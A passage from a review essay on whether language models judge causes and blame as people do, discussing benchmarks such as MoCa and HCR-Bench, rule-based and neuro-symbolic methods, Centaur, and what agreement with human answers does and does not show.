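| No | 49 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 1 |

On the 97 stories with a clear human answer, the model was right 65% of the time, so most of its errors were failures to recognise disagreement among people. It also did much worse on "no" stories than on "yes" stories. Kazemi and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models rate causal relationships as stronger than people do.

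Kazemi and colleagues also argue that the model sometimes misses the effect of norms. In their example, a company's computer deletes some infected spam emails if two people are logged in at once. Alice is allowed to log in that morning and Zoe is not, but both do, and the emails are deleted. Kazemi and colleagues expect people to deny that Alice caused this, whereas Gemini said that she did. But the answer they list for this story is also "yes", so most of the 25 participants apparently agreed with Gemini. The norm might still have made people less inclined to name Alice, but testing that would require a second version in which Zoe also has permission.

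Newer reasoning models did no better. Kazemi and colleagues combined the stories with 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. On the combined task, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 54.0%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 54.5%. On a task that involved counting objects, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%. Longer reasoning evidently helps much more with counting than with predicting what people will call a cause. The ambiguous stories may also have lowered the scores on the causal task, as they did for Gemini. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

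Work on more recent models changes one feature at a time within the same situation, which avoids the confounding in MoCa. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares neutral descriptions of everyday acts with versions that add a positive or negative emotion. Most models found the acts more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones, though GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash reacted much less. Four people who rated 100 of the situations showed a different pattern from most models, perhaps because they took a negative emotion as a sign of extenuating circumstances. Four raters are too few to show what people in general think, but their answers suggest that a model that ignores emotion isn't necessarily closer to people than one that reacts to it in the wrong direction.

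*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that models rely more than people do on explicit practical justifications and less on emotional and implicit cues. In its human survey, changing the relationships between the people in a situation shifted judgements most, ahead of changes to emotions or consequences.

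## Building the theories into a model

Nie and colleagues found that a model can recognise a factor in a story without giving it the weight people do. Researchers have tried to correct this in three ways. Some write a theory into a prompt or program that takes the model through it step by step, as Jin and colleagues did with MoralCoT. Others use the language model only to read the story and use a separate cognitive model to make the judgement. A third group trains the model on human judgements, so that it learns from them how much each factor should count.

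### Walking a model through a theory of causation

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *HCR-Reasoner*, applied the first approach to causal judgement. HCR stands for "human-like causal reasoning". The method has three stages, and the language model carries out most of the first two.

It begins by reading a story and a question such as "Did X cause Y?", and listing the events that contributed to the outcome. For each event, it records whether the event happened, its position in time (numbered from 0) and whether the question is about it. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each event:

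- Was it necessary, so that the outcome would not have happened without it?
- Was it sufficient, so that the outcome would have happened whatever the other events did?
- Does it meet the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause?
- Did it violate a norm, either statistical or prescriptive?
- Was it intended, meaning that someone knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad outcome?

Finally, a fixed set of rules turns these answers into a verdict.

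| The event was | Verdict |
|---|---|
| necessary and sufficient | a cause |
| not sufficient, and not a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition | not a cause |
| sufficient but not necessary (either event was enough) | a cause if it came first; if the events were simultaneous, norms and intention decide |
| a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, but not sufficient (several events were needed) | a cause if it violated a norm or was intended; otherwise, only if its timing makes it more responsible than every other event |

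The paper's main example is about two factory workers. Janet works in maintenance, and oiling the machines is her job. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil them, but it isn't her responsibility. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices but doesn't oil it either, and a few days later it breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown?

| | Necessary | Sufficient | Violated a norm | Intended |
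|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet doesn't oil the machine | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kate doesn't oil the machine | yes | no | no | yes |

The machine broke only because neither of them oiled it, so the last rule applies. Kate violated no norm, but she knew the machine had no oil, so her omission counts as intended and the verdict is yes. Janet would get the same verdict, because she neglected her job. The rules determine whether each event counts as a cause but don't rank the causes. "Intended" is a loose label here, since Kate need not have wanted the machine to break. It is closer to the foresight that Kirfel and Lagnado studied than to intention in Kleiman-Weiner's sense.

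Another example shows how the rules can change a model's answer. Alex mistakenly tells his fellow gardener Benni that a green can holds the fertiliser their employer has chosen. The can holds a different chemical, and the plants that receive both products dry up. The benchmark's answer is that Benni did not cause this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that he did, whether it answered directly, reasoned step by step or first saw worked examples, because the plants would have survived without him. With HCR-Reasoner, it judged that Benni had violated no norm and foreseen no harm, and that Alex's mistake came earlier, so the answer was no. Claude still had to make the hardest judgement itself. The employer had told both gardeners to use only one product, and Claude had to decide that Benni had not broken that rule, since he thought he was obeying it.

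### Does the first event win, or the last?

The paper is inconsistent about which event is the cause when each was enough on its own. According to its prose and proofs, the cause is the earliest event, because it brings about the outcome before the others can. But the pseudocode selects the event with the highest position number, which is the latest.

Two examples suggest that the pseudocode is wrong. In the first, Louie will win a bet if he makes either a layup or a three-point shot in a basketball game. He makes the layup at the start and the three-pointer at the end, and the listed answer is that he won because of the layup. In the second, Sophia's party will have dessert if she bakes either a cake or cookies. She bakes the cake first, and the listed answer is that the cookies were not the reason the party had dessert. The pseudocode would give the opposite answer in both cases. The error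 appears in both the October 2025 version and the May version, which called the method *AC-REASON*, so anyone who rebuilds the method from the pseudocode should reverse that line.

The earliest-event rule matches Henne and colleagues' finding that people favour the earlier of two events when either alone was enough to cause the outcome. But the first event to occur is not always the first to take effect. If Billy threw his stone first but Suzy's reached the bottle before his, the rule would select Billy's throw unless the model had also listed the hits as events.

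The role of timing is even less clear when several events were needed for the outcome. The prompt has the model judge which event is more responsible given their order, but doesn't specify whether earlier or later events count for more. In the gardening story, Claude judged the earlier event more responsible, whereas people usually choose the later one in such cases, for example the last basket in a close game.

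### What the rules leave out

The rules cannot represent supersession, where one event seems less of a cause because another was abnormal. In one story, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but both do. Under the rules, the black wire did not cause the short circuit because it violated no norm and did not touch the battery before the red one, which matches the listed answer.

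In another story in the paper, a computer deletes emails if two people log in at once. Billy and Suzy, who are both allowed to log in, do so at the same time without knowing what will happen. Under the rules, the same reasoning implies that Suzy did not cause the deletion, but the listed answer is that she did. People seem to discount the black wire because the red one was out of place. When several events are needed, the rules don't account for whether the *other* event violated a norm, so they give the same answer for both stories.

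HCR-Reasoner also leaves out the reversal found by Icard and colleagues, in which people see a rule-breaker as less of a cause when either event was enough. If two such events happen together, it asks the model which is more responsible given the norms and intentions. The prompt doesn't specify whether breaking a norm makes an event more or less responsible, but Zhang and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that people treat abnormal events as more causal. A model that applied this summary to the motion-detector story would see the rule-breaker as more of a cause, the opposite of what people do.

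### How much the rules help

Zhang and colleagues first tested HCR-Reasoner on the causal judgement questions in Big-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult tasks for language models. Of the 187 questions, 141 are about causes and 46 are about whether someone acted intentionally. The answer key comes from experiments with people. HCR-Reasoner raised GPT-4's accuracy from 66.84% to 75.51%, or about 16 more correct answers, and also improved the five other models in this test. On the intention questions alone, GPT-4 did slightly worse with HCR-Reasoner than without it.

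With the method, all six models scored higher than the average person, who scored 69.60%, though the best human rater scored 100%. This does not mean that the models judge causes better than people do, because the answer key records only the majority's yes or no for each story. A 51 to 49 split gets the same label as a unanimous verdict. If people divided 70 to 30 on every story, the average person would score 70%.

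The researchers then built a larger test, HCR-Bench. They cleaned the Big-Bench Hard set, leaving 133 questions, and used a language model to write new versions, for a total of 1,093. The short circuit, for example, became a greenhouse that floods when two valves are open. Each new version was meant to keep the original's labels for necessity, norms and the other factors, while changing the setting and adding or removing details. This table compares accuracy on the causal questions in Big-Bench Hard with accuracy on HCR-Bench:

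| Model | Big-Bench Hard, direct | with HCR-Reasoner | HCR-Bench, direct | with HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.25% | 70.14% | 62.67% | 64.78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.89% | 71.63% | 64.87% | 67.52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.45% | 69.93% | 63.49% | 67.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.23% | 72.62% | 63.68% | 70.54% |
| GPT-4o | 54.89% | 70.50% | 58.65% | 68.07% |
| GPT-4 | 62.48% | 74.61% | 63.77% | 71.82% |

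HCR-Bench is partly circular as a test of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, because they had already used that algorithm to check the generated items. This check favours items on which the algorithm and the answer key agree. People might judge some of the rewritten stories differently from the originals, and the check would not detect this. Four participants answered 100 of the questions and matched the key between 60% and 69% of the time, but four people are too few to establish what most people would say.

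The circularity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The Big-Bench Hard answers came from people, and four of the six models gained more on that test than on HCR-Bench. The researchers also ran an ablation study, adding one stage at a time to see which contributed most. The circularity is a bigger problem there because they ran that study on HCR-Bench.

| Model | Direct answer | Events listed | Factors added | Fixed rules added |
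|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.77% | 62.31% | 64.32% | 71.82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.68% | 58.83% | 60.93% | 70.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.09% | 58.28% | 58.92% | 69.72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.87% | 64.41% | 67.98% | 67.52% |

For most models, nearly all the improvement came from the fixed rules. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which did slightly worse with the rules than when it combined the factors itself. The pattern fits Nie and colleagues' observation that recognising a factor and weighing it are separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4 at every stage, though the rules narrowed the gap to about two points. But the rules were also used to check the test, which may explain some of their apparent benefit.

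The researchers also compared mistakes in the labels with mistakes in the final answers, and concluded that only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned faithfully, while GPT-4 seemed to rely on a shortcut based on necessity. This result is hard to interpret because the rules combine the labels in the same way whichever model supplies them, so a difference between models may only show which labels each one tends to get wrong. The researchers regard the method as incomplete because it may overlook some factors, and because a language model alone can't judge reliably enough whether the Halpern-Pearl definition is met.

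### Using a language model to read the story

Psychologists have mathematical models of moral judgement, such as the universalization formula, but these take numbers as input, not stories. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) used GPT-4 to supply the numbers. An earlier workshop version presented this as an alternative to black-box methods of aligning AI systems with human morality.

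They used the stories in MoralExceptQA about queueing, property and the pool, and compared three designs:

1. GPT-4 decides which features matter, such as whether the stranger threatens Hank's son, and gives each story a value for each feature. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the human answers.
2. The features come from psychological theories instead. For the pool, they include whether the children in the art tent will be distracted and how badly the child needed to jump. GPT-4 supplies the values and a regression finds the weights.
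3. GPT-4 supplies values for the same theory-based features, but a published cognitive model makes the prediction. No such model existed for the pool stories, so those still used a regression.

For the property stories, the cognitive model in the third design is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here *p* is the predicted proportion of people who approve, "offer" is what the stranger pays Hank, and "cost" is the price of repairing the damage. Half of people approve when the offer is β times the cost, and γ sets how quickly approval rises as the offer grows. If β were 2, an offer of $1,000 to break windows worth $500 would divide people evenly. In this design, GPT-4 estimates the price of the windows but doesn't judge Hank.

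The table compares the results with GPT-4's own predictions. The mean error is the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions of people who approve.

| | F1 | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.18 | 84.29% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.01 | 72.13% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 features, fitted weights | 83.58 | 83.33% | 0.10 |
| Theory features, fitted weights | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.10 |
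| Theory features, cognitive model | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.11 |
| Human feature values, cognitive model | 88.27 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasise a gain of almost 20 points in F1 over the previous best result, InstructGPT with MoralCoT. Most of that gain came from using GPT-4, which scored 83.18 without any theory. The hybrids predicted the majority verdict about as well as GPT-4 alone.

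They also may not have been scored on the same stories. An accuracy of 84.13% is impossible with 148 stories but matches 106 correct out of 126, and the other accuracies for the methods based on feature values also fit 126. If those methods were scored on 126 stories, the first two hybrids' scores differed by one story.

The hybrids predicted how divided people were with an average error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4. This is useful because chat models are often poor at capturing disagreement. But the regressions learned their weights from the proportions of human answers, which GPT-4 on its own did not have, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting rather than the choice of features.

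MoralCoT, which had helped InstructGPT, lowered GPT-4's F1 by 16 points, and a generic chain-of-thought prompt lowered it by six. Once a model can predict the human verdict without help, prescribed steps may lead it away from a good answer. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), however, explicit moral structure in the prompt consistently improved the accuracy of 12 open-source models on four moral datasets. The gains were largest when the prompt asked for reasoning from first principles or combined a list of basic human values with the ethics of care. These results suggest testing a theory-based prompt on each new model before relying on the prompt.

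Predictions were best when they used people's own estimates of the features. GPT-4 was better than people at estimating the cost of the damage to Hank's neighbour's property, since people often guessed too high. But someone who thinks the windows cost $2,000 judges Hank on that basis, even if they cost $500. In the fishing story, GPT-4's estimates of how everyone would fare again closely matched the researchers' assumptions, while people's did not. Accurate features can therefore make a model of human judgement worse if it leaves out people's mistakes about the facts.

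The first design did almost as well as the theory-based ones, and many of the features GPT-4 proposed overlapped with those in the theories. Kwon and colleagues hope that language models could speed up psychological research by suggesting factors for people to test. But GPT-4 may have learned some of its features from published psychology, so the overlap is only weak evidence that it could find factors nobody has thought of.

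### Training on human judgements

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the best-known early system trained on moral judgements. Delphi was a language model trained on a large collection of people's verdicts about everyday acts so that it could give verdicts on new ones. But a later version, Delphi++, did no better on MoralExceptQA's property stories than answering "no" every time, so training on many ordinary cases had evidently not enabled it to recognise when an unusual case is an exception.

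Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues instead trained a model, Centaur, on data from experiments, and described it in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. Centaur learned to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices.

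The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training, and it predicted their behaviour better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar subject. This generalisation is stronger evidence than a good score on familiar experiments, because the model cannot simply reuse answers to the same task. Centaur is also one of the Llama versions in which Cheung and colleagues found no strong omission bias.

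Critics dispute what these predictions explain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour *without* cognition. Centaur proposes no mental mechanism, and the same method could fit data on any behaviour, human or not. The cognitive models it outperforms are less accurate, but each is based on a falsifiable claim about how people decide. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that Centaur's developers assume, without defending it, that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of, a view called functionalism.

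These objections concern explanation, so they matter less to someone who only wants a prediction. But most experiments in psychology ask participants to choose between gambles, remember items or learn which option pays best. Success at predicting those responses is weak evidence about whether a model would name Billy or Suzy as the cause of a broken horse.

More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual scores depend on human labels or on other language models that simulate them. Models trained this way can therefore inherit the views of whoever supplied the labels.

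*MoralReason* (2025) instead trains models to follow a chosen moral theory. It takes 680 ambiguous scenarios annotated by people and adds examples of how a utilitarian, a deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties and rules) and a virtue ethicist would reason about each. The training rewards a model both for reaching the decision the theory recommends and for reasoning as the theory requires. The paper reports that models learned to apply a theory to new scenarios. This is useful if a developer has already decided which theory to follow, but it can move a model further from most people's judgements, since a consistent utilitarian would push the man off the footbridge.

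A model can also be trained without a fixed target. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued about dilemmas in a tournament, judged the arguments itself and learned from the results. This method assumes that better arguments lead to better judgements. The model rated the quality of arguments much as human annotators did. Rewarding good arguments made it more consistent and apparently taught it to argue and to commit to a verdict, but did not improve its moral judgement on held-out benchmarks. The paper describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable".

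### Accuracy, transparency and new cases

Researchers have tried all three approaches on MoralExceptQA. Delphi++ had an F1 of 58, GPT-4 with MoralCoT 67, and the best feature-based models 84. But Delphi++ was built on a much older language model, and GPT-4 reached 83 with no theory, so the language model probably explains more of these differences than the approach does. The theories seem to help most where a model has the relevant facts but combines them differently from people. HCR-Reasoner stopped Claude from treating necessity as enough to make Benni a cause, and Kwon's regressions turned GPT-4's estimates into realistic proportions.

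HCR-Reasoner and the feature-based models also make mistakes easier to locate. If HCR-Reasoner blames the wrong gardener, a reader can check whether the language model mislabelled a norm or the rules combined correct labels badly. If the feature-based model's judgement of Hank's case is too lenient, the reader can check the estimated price of the windows. A reader can't check a verdict from Delphi or Centaur this way. The labels still come from a language model, though, and wrong ones can be hard to notice.

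The comparison is partly reversed for new cases. Delphi and Centaur can answer a question about anything, although the answer may be poor. HCR-Reasoner can take any story about particular causes, but if its rules omit something that matters to people, it will repeat the same mistake in every story of that type. The feature-based models are the narrowest. The questions about the art tent can't be used to judge someone who cuts in line, and a new rule needs new features and usually new human answers from which to learn the weights. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* shows a way to combine approaches by training small models on the structured reasoning of larger ones. This improved the small models without making them slower to run. They no longer need the prompt, but their verdicts become harder to trace.

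A natural next step for causal judgement would be to replace HCR-Reasoner's yes-or-no rules with Icard's formula. The language model already determines whether the outcome needed both events or only one, and whether either event violated a norm. With a number for how normal each event was, the formula would produce graded answers and cover both supersession and the reversal. Those numbers would be difficult to find. As with the price of the windows, they have to reflect how normal an event seems to the people whose judgements the formula is meant to predict. A language model's estimate could be more accurate than theirs but predict their judgements less well.

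## What agreement shows, and when it is wanted

As the example of the broken windows showed, accuracy and agreement with people are different goals. Agreement is easy to overinterpret. Some people infer from a model's human-like answers that it reasons as people do, and others hold that models ought to judge as people do. Both conclusions depend on premises that often go unstated.

### From the same answers to the same reasoning

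The inference from answers to reasoning rests on two claims:

- The model gives the same answers as people across many stories.
- Only a similar way of reasoning could produce that match.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B, usually running each model 100 times per experiment. One experiment was Knobe's story about the chairman, which has too few conditions for a correlation. For the other seven, the table gives the correlation between people's average answers and each model's. An asterisk marks a correlation that was not statistically significant, and a dash means the model gave too few valid answers.

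| Experiment | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When deception is permissible | 0.96 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Questionnaire on moral values | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44* | 0.71 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Whether consent was valid | 0.58* | – | 0.13* | 0.39* |
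| Who caused an outcome | 0.68 | −0.01* | 0.24* | 0.40* |

GPT-4 came closest to people overall, and all the models did comparatively badly on consent and causation. The consent correlations are uncertain because they are based on only nine averages per model, so GPT-4's true value could be anywhere between −0.14 and 0.90. The high correlations for the second hindsight experiment are probably too high, because some questions used a scale from 0 to 100 and others a scale from 1 to 7. A model's answers would correlate with people's if it simply used each scale as instructed.

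The causation experiment was Icard's, with the motion detector. Breaking a rule makes people rate someone as more of a cause when the outcome needed both people, but as less of one when either was enough. All four models also gave the rule-breaker higher ratings in the first situation. In the second, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 lowered their ratings, as people do, though each drop was small enough to be chance. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro raised theirs. This second effect is the most informative one, and GPT-4 got its direction wrong even though it had the best correlation with people. Claude 2.1 got the direction right despite having no correlation with them.

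The experiment on rules had a similar result. People judged whether someone had broken a rule, in stories that varied whether the person went against its wording, whether they defeated its purpose, and whether that purpose was good. Defeating the purpose affected the answers of both people and all four models much more when the purpose was good. In people, disapproval seems to explain this, because whether the purpose was good made no further difference once the analysis controlled for how badly they thought the person had behaved. It still made a difference in GPT-4, although GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. Only Gemini Pro showed the full human pattern, although its answers had a lower correlation with people's, at 0.62.

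Newer models can also match people's verdicts while differing in the judgements behind them. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across these cases as people did. But they rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five models, competitive motives were less strongly linked to the judgement of character than they were in people.

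### Less variety than people

Almeida and colleagues also found that the models' answers usually varied much less than people's. In the original experiment on the chairman, about a fifth of participants disagreed with the majority on each version of the story. In every valid run, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro said the harm was intentional and the help was not. On average, the models' answers varied nearly as much as people's only in the experiment on rules, even though the researchers had set the temperature fairly high to encourage variety.

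Effects look larger when answers vary less, because Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. A difference of half a point gives a *d* of 0.25 if the spread is 2 points, but a *d* of 1 if the spread is half a point. In the first hindsight experiment, the largest human effect was 0.83, while the effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. A psychologist who tried out an experiment on these models would expect a much clearer result from people than people would give.

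### Answers from memory

A model might match people because its training data included descriptions of the experiment. The chairman story has appeared in many articles, usually with the result, so a model could reproduce the result without judging the chairman.

Memory can't explain all the matches, though. GPT-4 matched people well on deception stories that Almeida and colleagues took from a then-unpublished manuscript, and on hindsight stories they took from a 2023 paper. Publication doesn't guarantee a match either, since the models did badly on Icard's stories, which had been public since 2017.

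A more systematic test uses questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a test from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into CausalProbe 2024, a collection of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. In the hard version, the wrong options are false causal claims about the same article. The table compares the scores with those on three other tests.

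| Test | Where the text comes from | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | recent, written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | news from 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | news from 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

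Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge that the model already has or finds in the text, and level 2 is working out something new. They conclude from the falling scores that language models can do only level 1 reasoning.

The scores don't establish this, because the tests differ in difficulty as well as age. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer. The easy and hard versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles and are equally new, yet every model scored lower on the hard one. Chi and colleagues give no human scores, so a careful reader might also choose some of the answers marked wrong.

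Chi and colleagues also checked whether the models had already seen the text by measuring the probabilities they gave to its least predictable words. The two Llama models gave these words higher probabilities in CausalProbe than in the older tests, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that CausalProbe was new to them. The usual reasoning is the opposite, since training on a text raises the probabilities a model gives to its words. The publication dates are better evidence that the models hadn't seen the articles.

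Those dates protect the test only for a while. The training data of a model built in 2026 may well include news from early 2024, so a high score would not settle the question the test was designed to answer.

### Causal parrots

Chi and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on scores. A language model predicts each word from the ones before it, but sentences often don't follow the order of cause and effect. For example, "School closed because of the rain" mentions the effect first. This shows that word order alone is a poor guide to causes. It doesn't show that a model can use nothing else, since people also speak one word at a time and aren't limited to word order.

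*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that records of which things occur together don't determine what causes what unless one adds causal assumptions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation alone can't show whether chocolate causes prizes or wealth causes both. Since a language model learns from a fixed record of text, it might seem unable to learn about causes at all.

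Zečević and colleagues point out that some of the text that language models are trained on states causal assumptions. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by taking measurements on many mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. A model trained on the encyclopedia can learn that the words "altitude", "causes" and "temperature" go together, and can then answer a causal question from that correlation between words. The researchers conjecture that this is the only way language models get causal questions right. If so, the models are "causal parrots", which recite causal facts without understanding them.

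To prove the conjecture, someone would have to find where the causal facts in the training data came from, show that repeating them was the best way to reduce the training error, and show that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer.

One of their tests undermines the conjecture, at least in its simplest form. They asked models questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of these correctly when it saw no worked examples, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 may have seen the questions, because an earlier version of the paper was already online. But it also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". The researchers did not list these six among the possibly leaked items, and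 GPT-4 is unlikely to have read what these things cause. It could have learned the general rule that causes form chains, but applying a rule to new cases takes more than reciting facts.

These are short yes-or-no questions, and answering "yes" to every question about chains of letters would have scored 75%. They are also about whether one thing leads to another, while the merry-go-round story is about who broke the horse. That story includes all the causal facts, so even a perfect memory for causal facts would not explain why a model names Billy and not Suzy. A model that only repeats its training text could name Billy only by repeating how people talk about rule-breakers.

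### Small changes in wording

If a model responds to the meaning of a story, its answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the meaning does. The second check is less common but at least as revealing. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) altered 30 moral scenarios from earlier research to change their meaning while keeping the wording close. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him".

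In another item, someone always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average morality rating of 2.56, which fell to −0.32 when the person instead paid off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o mini's rating went from 3.70 to 3.81. People and the model both rated the original behaviour as good, so the original version alone would not show how little the model's rating depended on what the money was for. This is one item and a small model from 2024, but it shows why a match on published wording needs checking with altered versions.

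Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changes some answers. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote five versions of each prompt and gave them to two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same choice in 76% of cases. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows that wording can change people's answers too, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a model unlike people. To resemble people, a model would have to be inconsistent in the same cases as they are.

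### Written reasons as evidence

A model's chain of thought does not necessarily show how it reasons. MoralCoT improved InstructGPT's verdicts even though the model's written answers about the purpose of the rules were poor, and in Madur's comparison the theories that models cited changed more often than their verdicts did.

Worked examples in a prompt make the problem worse. In the study by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-3's score on causal chains rose from 45% to 100% when the prompt included a few solved problems. The researchers say they could no longer tell whether the model understood the task or was copying the steps in the examples. They add that children sometimes do arithmetic the same way, following a procedure without understanding why it works.

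### Predicting people without copying them

Someone could reply that these objections demand too much. Icard's formula predicts how people rate causes without assuming that they multiply *p* by *q* in their heads. A cognitive model can be useful and even explanatory without describing the mechanism, and on this view a language model should not be held to a higher standard.

The reply is right that the mechanism needn't match. Almeida and colleagues similarly distinguish the physical processes, which differ between brains and computer chips, from the "abstract logic" that connects a story to an answer, which could be the same. This suggests a weaker conclusion, that a model probably follows something like the same rule as people if it gives human answers even in cases designed to separate rival theories, such as the reversal in Icard's experiment. By that standard, there is some evidence that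 Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 follow a similar rule to people, and evidence that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro do not.

We learn more from a successful prediction when it comes from a compact formula than when it comes from a language model. Icard's formula has two adjustable numbers for each pair of events, and it would have been wrong if people had rated rule-breakers as more of a cause in every version. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it could match people in many ways. The dispute about Centaur is largely about this difference.

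More direct evidence would come from inside a model. If researchers found an internal pattern that tracked whether an outcome needed one event or two, and could reverse the model's causal judgement by altering that pattern, they would know that the model used this distinction. Jin and colleagues made a cruder internal change to four open models so that they refused less often, and the models' choices in trolley problems moved closer to people's. Part of the original gap therefore came from a tendency to refuse sensitive questions, not from a different view of whom to save. The experiment doesn't show what the models base their choices on.

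### When human answers set the standard

A model should judge as people do only if people's judgements are the right standard for the question, which is true of some questions but not others.

Agreement with human judgement is most plausibly wanted when the question is about what people mean. If a car that ran a red light collides with one that had a green light, someone who asks what caused the crash wants to hear about the red light. An answer that lists both drivers, the road surface and the invention of the car would be correct in a sense, but it wouldn't answer the question the person meant to ask. The right answer here depends on how people ordinarily use the word "cause", so a model that departs from that use is making a mistake.

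Ordinary people and scholars can both be authorities on what a word means, and even there they can disagree. In the consent experiment that Almeida and colleagues repeated, some characters thought carefully before agreeing to something, while others were able to think carefully but didn't. People rated the second group's consent at least as valid as the first's, with an average of 6.38 for the second group and 5.98 for the first. Scholars of philosophy, law and medical ethics usually hold that consent is valid only if the decision was autonomous. The models gave lower ratings when the person hadn't thought it through, which put them further from ordinary people and closer to the scholars. A model should match ordinary people's judgements if it is used to predict what a jury will say, but probably not if it advises a hospital on its consent forms.

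### Mistakes that agreement would preserve

In other cases, a rule of inference shows that people are wrong. Treating two independent causes as related, as the students did in the collider experiments, is an error however many people make it. Hindsight is another example. Two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a pedestrian. People who learn about the accident tend to think it was more likely beforehand than people who learn that nothing happened do, but the outcome can't have changed that likelihood. When the same participants see both outcomes, the difference nearly disappears, which suggests that they don't endorse it.

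When they saw one outcome, most of the models had this bias more strongly than people, judging by the effect sizes. Suppose that learning about the accident raises people's estimate of the risk by 10 points and a model's by 30. Reducing the model's error to zero would make it more accurate throughout, but it would become more like people only until the error reached 10 points, and less like them after that. Almeida and colleagues point out that a developer who measured only agreement with people would stop before the bias was gone.

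Not every effect of outcomes is a mistake of this kind. When people saw both outcomes, they still assigned more blame to the driver who hit someone than to the other driver, and so did GPT-4. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can affect how much blame someone deserves, and probability theory cannot settle the question.

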